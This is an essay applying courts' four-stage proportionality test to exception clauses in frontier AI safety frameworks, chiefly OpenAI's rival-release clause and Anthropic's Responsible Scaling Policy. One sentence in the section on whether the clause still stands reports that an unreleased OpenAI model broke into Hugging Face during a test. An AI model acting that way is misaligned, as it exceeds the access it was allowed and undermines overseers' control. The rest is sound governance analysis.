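# Proportionality Review of Exceptions to Frontier AI Safety Commitments

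## Safety commitments, exception clauses and the four-stage test

Courts in many countries use proportionality review to decide whether a government may limit a right. The judge asks four questions in a fixed order: whether the government has a legitimate aim, whether its measure would advance that aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the gain justifies the loss to the person whose right it is. Lawyers developed the method for police orders and statutes, but it may also suit a newer kind of document, the safety commitment, in which a developer of the most capable ("frontier") AI models publicly undertakes to test them for dangerous capabilities and to apply stated safeguards. Some of these commitments contain an exception clause, which lets the developer relax or set aside a safeguard in stated circumstances, such as when a competitor has gone ahead without it. One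 way to judge whether an exception is justified is to ask the courts' four questions.

### What developers promise

In most safety commitments, the developer names a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it owes stronger safeguards. A common one is the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The developer tests new models against the threshold. Once a model reaches it, the developer must better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. It must also make misuse harder, for instance by training the model to refuse certain requests and by monitoring its output. The expensive part of the commitment is that the developer will not release the model, or will stop developing it, if the safeguards are not ready.

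METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies. Nine had stated conditions for withholding a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. The promises vary in how strictly they bind the company. xAI required its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry before release. Amazon promised not to deploy a model over its threshold until it had found appropriate safeguards. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on the advice of an internal safety group, and may accept any remaining risk. All twelve companies also provided for revising their policies.

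These frameworks are mostly voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, and noted that a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some of the practices into law. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework and comply with it. This gives the framework some legal force, presumably including its exceptions.

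### Why developers want exceptions

Suppose a developer finishes a model that crosses its biology threshold and needs three months to build the safeguard it promised. In the second week, a rival releases an equally capable model without such a safeguard.

The developer now has a commercial reason to want release from its commitment, since its customers can leave for the rival while it waits. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, describes safety spending as a cost that rivals can undercut, and argues that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. The developer can also appeal to the public interest, arguing that anyone who wants help with a weapon can already get it from the rival, so another ten weeks of waiting would protect almost nobody, while the more careful company would lose revenue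 and standing that it could have used for safety work. This argument is serious, but it is also convenient for the people who make it, because they profit if others believe it. The developer's release also gives the next company a reason to do the same.

If a safety commitment has no exceptions, a company that finds it too burdensome can still rewrite it or quietly stop keeping it. An openly stated exception with conditions may protect the public better than either.

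### Four ways to depart from a commitment

People use "exception" loosely for four different actions the developer in this example could take. Each needs different proof, so it is useful to distinguish them.

With a triggered exception, the promise applies to the model, but a clause in the commitment allows the developer to set the promise aside. The developer must first establish the fact that triggers the clause, which here is that a rival has released a comparable model without comparable safeguards. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has a clause of this type. A developer that uses such a clause admits that it owed the safeguard and has to justify departing from it.

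A commitment can instead depend on rivals' conduct from the start. If the developer had promised the safeguard only while other leading developers used one, the rival's release would have ended the duty. Others could dispute whether the condition still held, but if it didn't, the developer would not have departed from its commitment. Google DeepMind's framework, as METR quotes it, has a mild version that lets the company treat its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to models of similar capability. Such conditions can also push towards caution. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which developers would pause certain work whenever a shared auditor told them that another developer's model had failed its evaluations. It warns that this might count as a restraint on output under antitrust law, because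 one firm's failure would hold back another firm's products. It also cites OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building human-level general AI first, and criticises the Charter for not defining which projects qualify or how close they must be.

A marginal-risk justification is an argument about quantities, which a developer can make with or without an exception clause. Suppose, for illustration, that other developers' models create a 10 in 1,000 chance of severe harm over the next year (the baseline risk). The developer's own model, released without the promised safeguard, would carry a 4 in 1,000 chance (its absolute risk). But in three of those four cases the culprit would otherwise have used a rival's model, so the release raises the total only from 10 to 11 in 1,000, a marginal risk of 1 in 1,000. A developer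 that wants to proceed will cite the marginal risk, while critics will cite the absolute risk. Meta built a similar comparison into its threshold. In the framework that METR surveyed, the most serious level applied only where a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so help that people could get elsewhere might not count.

The developer could also amend the commitment, which changes the duty for every later model, whereas an exception leaves the duty in place and departs from it in one case. Amendments are common and often made for good reasons, because scientific understanding changes. Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2 when METR did its survey, and the company has since replaced it. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found commitments that appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification, and noted that outsiders cannot easily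 tell which revisions are legitimate without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

The four-stage test applies most directly to a triggered exception, because the developer has departed from an existing duty for a stated reason. In the test, an estimate of marginal risk serves as evidence of how much protection the public would lose. If a condition has lapsed or an amendment has removed the duty, a reviewer has no duty to hold the developer to, unless the commitment also requires the developer to justify the lapse or amendment.

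### The Pharmacy judgment

A German case from the 1950s shows how the test works. Under a Bavarian statute, the authorities could license a new pharmacy only if the public needed it and it would not harm neighbouring pharmacies so badly that they could no longer do their job properly. The authorities refused a licence to a qualified pharmacist, who complained to the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG). The German constitution guarantees the freedom to choose an occupation and lets the legislature regulate how people practise one.

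In the *Apotheken-decision* (1958), the BVerfG first considered the statute's purpose. Securing the public's supply of medicines could count as a reason for the statute, but protecting established pharmacists from competition never could, and the judges suspected that such rules often had that protective purpose. They held that a court must then examine whether an interest of the highest importance is in danger and whether the statute can reduce that danger.

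Next, the judges compared the measure with milder ones. They distinguished three levels of interference: rules on how pharmacists work, requirements of training and skill, and conditions that no applicant can influence, such as the number of pharmacies already in town. The legislature may use a higher level only if it can show that measures at the level below would, with high probability, fail to deal with the danger. The judges also weighed the restriction against the interest it served. The more a rule restricts the choice of an occupation, the more important that interest has to be, and only severe dangers that are "provable or highly probable" can justify shutting out people who are fully qualified. The Bavarian rule failed, and Currie (1989) sums up the result in *Lochner Abroad* by saying that a sufficient supply of pharmacies does not entitle the state to keep new ones out.

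The judges of 1958 spoke of levels and did not yet recite four stages. Stone Sweet and Mathews (2008), in *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*, set out the developed form:

- At the stage of legitimate aim, the judge confirms that the government may pursue this purpose at all.
- Under suitability, the judge checks that the measure is rationally related to the purpose.
- Under necessity, the judge checks that the measure does not curtail the right more than the purpose requires.
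- In balancing, the judge weighs the benefit of the measure against the cost of infringing the right.

The order matters because a measure that fails on suitability or necessity is already disproportionate, so the judge never has to reach the weighing, which is the most contestable part. The test does not always favour the person who complains. Currie lists later cases on the freedom of occupation in which the same court upheld compulsory retirement for midwives and a ban on baking at night, but struck down a rule that licensed taxis only in cases of special need.

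### From Prussian police law to constitutional courts

Stone Sweet and Mathews trace proportionality to German writers on police law in the late eighteenth century, when "police" covered almost everything the state did for public welfare and safety. Carl Gottlieb Svarez, who drafted the Prussian legal code of 1794, taught that the state may demand a sacrifice of freedom only for a good that obviously outweighs it. His code empowered the police to take "the necessary measures" for public order, and from the 1880s Prussia's Higher Administrative Court used those words to annul police orders that went too far. In an 1886 case, the police had told a landowner to remove a post at the edge of his property because people might walk into it. The court held that he need only light it after dark. This was a necessity test, and for decades German judges mostly applied no further test. In a 1953 dissertation,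 Rupprecht Krauss argued that they should also weigh the public interest against the infringement, because under a necessity test alone a negligible public interest could justify a severe infringement if nothing milder would serve it.

After the Pharmacy judgment, the method spread across Europe and to Canada, South Africa, New Zealand and Israel. According to Stone Sweet and Mathews, virtually every effective system of constitutional justice had adopted its main tenets by the end of the 1990s, with the partial exception of the United States. The courts of the European Union, the European Court of Human Rights and the World Trade Organization also use it, usually in three stages, with no separate stage for the aim. In *Proportionality in Comparative Law*, Bomhoff (2022) is more cautious about this success story, which he calls the "received narrative". He reports a continuing dispute over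 whether judges in different countries apply the same test or only use the same words.

### Putting the commitment where the right stands

The test can be applied to AI by treating the safety commitment as the right and the exception as the limitation. The developer then has to give reasons for the exception, as the Bavarian government had to for its limitation, and the public is in the pharmacist's position.

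| Stage | The pharmacy rule | An exception to a safety commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Does the rule protect the supply of medicines, or only existing pharmacists? | Is the developer's reason one that may count at all? |
| Suitability | Can a cap on pharmacies avert the danger? | Would relaxing the safeguard in fact advance the aim? |
| Necessity | Would rules on training or practice do as well? | Would a less harmful measure do as well, such as release to vetted users only? |
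| Balancing | Is the danger grave enough to shut out a qualified applicant? | Does the gain justify the protection the public loses? |

No published work appears to apply these four stages to developers' own exceptions, so the application here combines the literatures on proportionality and frontier AI governance. The closest work, *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), uses the European Union's version of the test to ask when a regulator may require a developer to run a particular evaluation. In that setting, the test protects the developer from excessive regulatory burdens. When applied to exceptions, it protects everyone else, and the developer has to justify how its exceptions affect them.

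Bernal Pulido (2013), in *The Migration of Proportionality Across Europe*, argues that the reasons for using a legal method in its original setting cannot by themselves justify using it elsewhere. The case for applying the proportionality test to safety commitments rests on their structural similarity to constitutional rights cases. In both, someone has a protected interest, someone else has a reason to limit it, and the party with the reason would prefer to judge that reason itself. Lawyers have also used the test well beyond constitutional rights. Tischbirek (2017), in *Die Verhältnismäßigkeitsprüfung*, traces its movement in both directions between public and private law. Liefländer (2016), in *Towards Unity?*, studies necessity and proportionality in treaty clauses that let a state decide for itself to depart from a rule that otherwise binds it. These clauses are in some ways a closer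 match than the pharmacy example, because the state invoking one made the original promise, as a developer does.

The analogy with constitutional rights fails in several places, beginning with who makes the promise. A constitution binds the legislature whether or not the legislature agrees. The German judges wrote that the right would lose its value if lawmakers, whom it binds, could settle its content themselves. A private company can do this with its own commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes how developers design their commitments, define the risks, choose the tests and revise the text unilaterally. A reviewer can therefore measure an exception only against what the company chose to promise, and if that promise is vague, there is little to protect.

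No court reviews these exceptions, either. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their own frameworks, let alone whether a given departure was justified. The test may still be useful without outside enforcement. Svarez taught his principle to the Prussian crown prince as a rule for the state's own conduct, more than eighty years before Prussia had an administrative court to enforce it. Similarly, *BOK Proportionality Study* (2025), a draft from ForHumanity, which writes audit criteria for AI, would have organisations carry out a proportionality study of their own systems. It is less clear that a company can be trusted to do this honestly when a release is worth a great deal of money. Even an outside reviewer would probably get its powers from a contract, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal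 for outside control of frontier laboratories, concedes that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a laboratory facing a costly stop can withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad.

The people whom the commitment protects are not parties to the review. The Bavarian pharmacist knew that the authorities had refused him, had a right to complain, and had good reason to point out milder rules that would have worked. The possible victims of a weapon made with an AI model's help do not know who they are, have no standing under a document that a company wrote for itself, and may never hear of the exception. Unless somebody argues for them, the reviewer will hear only the developer's account of what is necessary. A mistake may also be permanent. The authorities could still license a pharmacist they had wrongly refused, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded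 them.

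## Reading the clause: what current exceptions allow and require

A reviewer has to begin with the wording of an exception, because it determines what the developer must prove. The most detailed clause about rivals is section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, published April 15, 2025). Anthropic deals with the same problem quite differently.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI uses two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open an unprecedented route to such harm, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently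 minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it promises such safeguards during development as well.

Section 4.3 lets the company lower these requirements. The trigger is that another frontier developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability, without safeguards comparable to the ones OpenAI has committed to. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area, on three conditions:

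- OpenAI assesses that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

The clause's trigger covers a rival that develops or releases a high-risk system, but OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary from the same day, mentions only a rival that "releases" one. Outsiders can test a released model but can seldom examine one that a company keeps for its own staff, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could rigorously confirm much about an unreleased system.

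It is also unclear whether OpenAI must confirm only what the rival did, or also that this raised the baseline risk. In the clause, OpenAI wrote that such a release "could" raise the risk, which does not clearly make the increase a condition. But in the summary, OpenAI promised to confirm first "that the risk landscape has actually changed". A reviewer should hold the company to this stricter reading, because the public is in almost the same position as before if hardly anybody uses the rival's model or the rival withdrew it after a day.

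The condition on overall risk gives the public most of its protection, and it is a version of the marginal-risk argument. In the earlier example, the developer's release without the promised safeguard would raise the total chance of severe harm from 10 to 11 in 1,000 over a year. OpenAI could call that increase too small to be meaningful. A critic could answer that the total has risen by a tenth and that, if the harm were 5,000 deaths, the increase would mean 5 more expected deaths a year. Section 4.3 gives no figure to settle this, and OpenAI makes the assessment itself. The baseline for the comparison also includes the risk from the rival's release. If the rival had raised the risk from 3 to 10 in 1,000, only the rise from 10 to 11 would count against OpenAI.

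The requirement to stay more protective than the rival sets a minimum that depends on the rival's safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI's promised safeguard would block 95% of attempts to get help with a weapon and the rival's blocks 10%. A safeguard that blocks 20% would still meet the requirement. If several rivals have released such models, OpenAI could measure itself against the weakest. The requirement therefore stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it does little to keep the company near its original promise.

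OpenAI does not specify in Section 4.3 who will receive the validating information, or whether the public acknowledgement must come before the model's release. The company's leadership makes the decision, as with other releases, and a board committee provides oversight. The adjustment has no end date and applies to a whole capability area, so it could cover every later model with the same ability, even after the rival has added its own safeguards. A narrower clause would cover one model and expire when the trigger no longer applied.

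OpenAI might be able to accept weaker safeguards without invoking section 4.3. Under section 4.2, its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, considering evidence that includes "the baseline risk from other deployments". This evidence may be meant only to inform decisions under section 4.3, but the group could also find weaker safeguards sufficient because rivals had already raised the baseline. OpenAI could then say that it had made no adjustment and so had nothing to confirm or acknowledge. A reviewer could close this gap by treating any decision that accepts weaker safeguards because of rivals' models as a use of section 4.3.

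The same section contains something like a necessity test. When the group asks for extra measures, it aims to keep them "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", as long as they still reduce the risk of severe harm. This protects OpenAI's releases from excessive safeguards, but Section 4.3 has no similar promise to protect the public by limiting exceptions.

### The reaction in April 2025

OpenAI said it included the clause because a rival's unsafeguarded model could raise the baseline risk and so limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. It said the floor was meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Section 4.3 contains nothing about customers or revenue, although a company losing both would have the strongest motive to use the clause.

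Fortune (2025) reported the next day that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The article contrasted the new framework with OpenAI's earlier position that it would not release any model above "medium risk". The clause does cover Critical models, but it applies only if a rival has released a similar model without comparable safeguards. Much of the contrast Fortune drew comes from OpenAI's general rule, which lets it release a High model once the safeguards are sufficient, whatever its rivals do.

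*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the newsletter ailabwatch, judged the new version clearly better than the old one, but underspecified and "totally inadequate", especially against misalignment (models acting in ways their developers did not intend). It said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards gave no level of assurance. This criticism concerned the whole document, but it matters even more for the exception, because nobody can measure how much protection an exception removes without knowing how much "sufficiently minimize" guarantees.

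Another blogger, thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion as a severe risk and found the company's argument "entirely unpersuasive". OpenAI now handles persuasion through other policies, and a developer that removes a risk from its framework no longer needs an exception for it.

### Whether the clause still stands, and whether anyone has used it

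Version 2 appears to be still in force. When OpenAI published a separate document for regulators in May 2026, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Then, during a test, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework but did not mention section 4.3. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the change as a rewrite. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" for its new training practices. No version 3 seems to have followed by early December, so a reviewer should apply section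 4.3 as it stands.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules, and it contains no exception for what rivals do. Under section 2.5, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds mitigations that sufficiently minimise the risk. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard under section 4.3 of its *Preparedness Framework* and the risk rose above the acceptable level, it would break this commitment, which California's Senate Bill 53 obliges it to keep. To reconcile the two documents, OpenAI could argue that a risk becomes acceptable once rivals impose it anyway, which the *Frontier Governance Framework* does not expressly rule out.

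No developer appears to have formally invoked a clause about rivals. OpenAI would have had to publicly acknowledge using section 4.3, and its statements about Astra, its first Critical model, contain no such acknowledgement. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra and would slow its development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI estimated the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. A company might well want to avoid that overhead if its rivals did not have it.

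OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) designated the model as Critical but concluded that new protections sufficiently minimised the risk for release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also planned to let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first.

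The Astra case shows how a company can test the limits of a commitment without using an exception. For Critical cyber capabilities, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. During August, OpenAI paused some training and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large paused training run on August 28, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

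Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on when the duty began and when the company had "specified" the standard. OpenAI can point to the stronger security requirements it defined after the Hugging Face incident. A sceptic can reply that some of the work continued while OpenAI was still writing the standard. OpenAI treated its conduct as compliance with its duty, not a departure from it, so it did not have to satisfy the conditions in section 4.3.

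### Anthropic's conditions and reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, has no clause like section 4.3 and less need of one, because Anthropic no longer promises to reduce the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals do. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of others, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen", which is further evidence that developers have not used their exceptions for rivals' conduct.

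For models that could help people with basic training make known biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests. This plan has no exception for rivals. Its duties to delay a model do depend on competitors, and Appendix A sets them out in three scenarios:

- **Anthropic in the lead.** If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed.
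- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction. It will delay until it can.
- **General upleveling.** If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

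A model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic's models could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly in part because of automated research. A model that only crosses a biology threshold does not qualify, so neither duty to delay would apply to it.

The scenarios also do not cover the case where competitive pressure is greatest. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to finish highly capable models, and one rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it is not in the lead and not all of its competitors have strong safety measures. If Anthropic went ahead, it would not be departing from a commitment, so a reviewer would have no exception to examine.

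OpenAI's policy keeps its safeguards as they are if the company cannot confirm what its rival did. By contrast, Anthropic must delay only when it has clear evidence of its lead or strong evidence of its competitors' safety, so poor evidence leaves it free to proceed. Once it has started a delay because of its lead, it may stop when it no longer believes the lead is significant, and the policy sets no standard of proof for that belief. The pharmacy judges instead put the burden of proof on the authority that wanted to restrict the right.

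Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. It would also "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the three scenarios. In April 2026, after readers asked for clarity, Anthropic (2026) stated explicitly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Outsiders cannot hold the company to this statement, because it permits a pause without requiring one.

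Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must explain whether, and if so why, the benefits justify the risks. Section 3.3 adds requirements if Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own marginal contribution to that risk is small. The report must then also cover how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with competitors', how this comparison affected its risk assessment, what benefits (if any) come from keeping its models or advancing further, and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation.

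If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, section 3.4 requires the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who choose part of the Board, to approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when the marginal risk is limited. In the earlier example, the developer would have to discuss the 4 in 1,000 as well as the 1 in 1,000.

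These duties are more extensive than OpenAI's, but they have two weaknesses. First, Anthropic itself decides whether the argument played a major role or only a partial one, and therefore whether the Board and the Trust must approve. Second, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, not with each release. If it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the four topics are required only in the Risk Report. The full justification could therefore appear months after the release.

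The closest thing to a general exception is a sentence in section 3.2. Once Anthropic has described its safeguards in a Risk Report, it will either keep to the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", usually in a later report. It should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk, but this requirement does not cover temporary changes. Anthropic can deviate without a trigger or a particular reason. Read alone, the sentence would let the company switch off a safeguard for ten weeks because a rival had none, and report this afterwards. That would be hard to reconcile with its plan to keep its protections against biological misuse at least as robust over time, and a reviewer should hold Anthropic to that plan.

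### Other developers and the Seoul commitments

The way a developer defines its threshold can have the same effect as an exception. Under Meta's "uniquely enable" wording, a rival's release of a similar model could move Meta's own model out of the most serious risk level, so Meta would not need an exception.

OpenAI avoided this problem in biology by comparing a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons similarly uses as its example a world with only the best AI models of 2023. When the baseline is fixed, a rival's release cannot put a model back below the threshold, so the developer must keep its promise or openly justify departing from it.

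Google DeepMind announced the third version of its framework in September 2025, in a post it updated in April 2026 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Under the security condition METR quoted, Google DeepMind only has to match its rivals, while OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival whose conduct it relies on to justify an exception. The promises METR recorded from xAI and Amazon do not themselves depend on what rivals do.

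The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, already include an exception worded in terms of proportionality. The developers promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Even then, they should share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments, as appropriate.

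This exception covers information rather than safeguards, but it is closer to the courts' test than either company's clause. It accepts only risk and commercial sensitivity as reasons, compares the harm of disclosure with its benefit, and offers confidential sharing as a less restrictive alternative to withholding information entirely. The wording leaves it unclear whether a developer must weigh the benefit in both cases or only when it cites commercial sensitivity. A developer could also use this exception to limit scrutiny of its use of another. For example, OpenAI might lower a safeguard under section 4.3, show the validating information only to a government, and argue that it had complied with both texts.

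### The clauses against the four stages

The largest gap in the companies' clauses is the lack of a necessity test. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to show that a milder step, such as releasing only to vetted users, would have failed. OpenAI's clause also states no aim, so once the company has established the trigger and met the conditions, it may lower its safeguards for any reason, including profit. It must limit the added risk but doesn't have to weigh it against any benefit, so it could make an exception that had no benefit as long as it was nearly harmless. Anthropic must weigh risks against benefits, but its policy doesn't limit how much risk a large enough benefit could justify.

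In the table, "requires" means the developer must satisfy the stage or address it in writing, and "implies" means a reviewer could fairly read the stage into the text. The table omits Anthropic's Appendix A and the conditions at Google DeepMind and Meta because they determine whether a duty exists.

| Clause | Trigger | Legitimate aim | Suitability | Necessity | Balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
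| OpenAI, section 4.3: adjustment after a rival's conduct | Requires rigorous confirmation | Omits | Omits | Implies that the cut should fit the changed risk; omits milder alternatives | Requires no meaningful rise in overall risk; omits the gain |
| OpenAI, section 4.2: rivals' models as baseline | Requires a review of rivals' deployments | Omits | Omits | Omits | Requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise risk; omits the gain |
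| Anthropic, sections 3.3 and 3.4: marginal-risk justification | Requires a finding that industry-wide risk is high | Implies, since Anthropic must state the benefits, but any benefit may count | Implies, since it must explain what going ahead would achieve | Omits | Requires an explanation of whether benefits justify risks |
| Anthropic, section 3.2: reported deviations | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits | Implies a limit on risk, for lasting changes only |
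| Seoul commitments: withholding information | Requires that disclosure would raise risk or reveal sensitive commercial information | Requires one of these two reasons | Implies that secrecy would prevent the harm | Implies, through sharing with trusted actors | Requires, at least for commercial information |

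## Testing the reason given and whether relaxing a safeguard would serve it

Before a reviewer can judge an exception, the developer has to say what it is for. OpenAI's clause on rivals doesn't require this and Anthropic's policy lets any benefit count, so the reviewer will usually have to ask. The reviewer then tests the answer at the legitimate aim and suitability stages. Courts are often lenient at both, but a reviewer of safety exceptions should spend more time on them, because most arguments about rivals depend on claims that can be checked at these stages.

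### Closed lists and open standards

The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950) contains closed lists of the aims for which a state may restrict certain rights. Under Article 8, a state may interfere with private life or correspondence only for national security, public safety, the country's economic well-being, the prevention of disorder or crime, the protection of health or morals, or the protection of other people's rights. The lists in Articles 9 to 11, on religion, expression and assembly, differ slightly. Only Article 8 includes economic well-being. Article 9 omits national security, so that aim might justify opening someone's letters but cannot by itself justify restricting their worship. Article 10 adds several aims, including the protection of information received in confidence.

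Canada's Charter allows "reasonable limits" on rights without listing the aims that can justify them. Since a 1986 case called *Oakes*, the courts have required a "pressing and substantial" aim. *Section 1*, Department of Justice Canada's guide to the case law, explains that the aim must be important, specific and consistent with the principles of a free and democratic society. It must also be the government's real aim at the time it adopted the measure. The government may later shift its emphasis but may not substitute a new purpose. It must prove on the balance of probabilities that its aim meets these requirements.

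A closed list stops a developer from inventing a new kind of reason when it needs one. But some items on the European lists are very broad, and a developer could justify almost any exception as "public safety". The Canadian standard allows reasons that nobody foresaw, but its rules that aims be specific and real make vague reasons harder to use.

A developer could publish a short list of acceptable aims for each safeguard before any rival acts, and the reviewer could then apply the Canadian rules to whichever aim the developer chose. The lists should differ, as they do in the Convention. For example, users' access might justify loosening a filter that blocks harmless biology questions, but it could hardly justify weakening the protection of a model's weights against theft.

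### The reasons developers give

The best reason for an exception is that it would lower the total risk from all developers' models, because the commitment exists to protect the same interest. Suppose a rival releases a model that is good at finding flaws in software. A developer might want to give its own model to the people who maintain that software before its promised safeguards are complete, so that they can fix the flaws before others exploit them. This aim is clearly acceptable, and reviewers consider at later stages whether early access would achieve it.

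Developers also say that a careful company should stay at the frontier. This reason should count only as a means to lower total risk, since one company's market position does not in itself benefit the public. The judges in the Pharmacy case similarly distinguished the supply of medicines from the prosperity of existing pharmacists. The developer therefore has to say how it would use its position to lower risk, for example by doing research that other companies adopt.

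National security appears in three of the four European lists and can clearly count, but a company is poorly placed to decide what national security requires and has an interest in the answer. The reviewer should expect a responsible public body to state the need, in confidence if necessary. Even then, the developer has passed only the first stage. *The ECtHR's suitability test in national security cases* (Jing, 2023) explains that the European Court of Human Rights also requires a restriction to be suitable for the security purpose the government asserts.

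Users' access to benefits can count as a reason for an exception if the developer names the users and the benefits. For example, a hospital laboratory has a real complaint if a filter keeps interrupting its vaccine work. The claim that people benefit from better AI is too general, because it is true of nearly every release and would justify nearly every exception.

Revenue alone should not count as a reason to relax a safeguard. According to the Department of Justice Canada, the Supreme Court of Canada has traditionally refused to accept cost or administrative convenience alone as a sufficient aim. It made an exception in 2004 for a provincial "fiscal crisis", but suggested that the finances of the whole government would have to be in danger. A developer close to insolvency might make a similar argument, but it would still have to show what the public would lose if the company failed. Preventing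 that loss, rather than the company's own, would be the aim. The European lists of accepted aims lead to the same result, because Article 8 includes the economic well-being of the country but not that of a firm.

### How the description of the aim decides the result

A developer can often get the result it wants by describing its aim at the right level of generality. Suppose a developer still needs ten weeks to finish a biology safeguard when a rival releases a similar model without one. The developer could describe the purpose of an early release in at least three ways.

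A company might say that it wants to "help the world develop AI safely". Nobody could object to this aim, and almost anything the company does might contribute to it a little, so the first two stages of the review would exclude almost nothing. Canadian courts are suspicious of such abstract aims. They also look for the aim of the measure that limits the right, which may differ from the aim of the legislation as a whole. Reviewers therefore shouldn't take the purpose of an exception from the company's mission.

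The developer might instead say that it wants to release this model now, without the safeguard. That only describes the exception. If the reviewer accepted it as an aim, the exception would automatically pass the necessity stage, because it would serve that aim perfectly and no milder measure could do as well. Canadian judges also forbid governments from presenting their chosen means as their objective.

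A better description would be "to keep university biologists from moving to the rival's unmonitored model during the next ten weeks". A reviewer can find out whether biologists are moving and whether the safeguard is the cause. The developer may also mention a broader purpose, as Canadian governments may, but the reviewer should test the narrower one. If the developer can't state a narrower purpose, it probably has no aim beyond releasing the model.

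### The collective-action argument

Anthropic gives the fullest version of the argument for staying at the frontier. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the danger from the others' models remains and the company loses its influence on research and policy, so its promise to stop could leave everybody less safe. Anthropic used this to justify an amendment that dropped its promise to keep its own absolute risk low whatever others did, but a developer asking for an exception would make the same argument.

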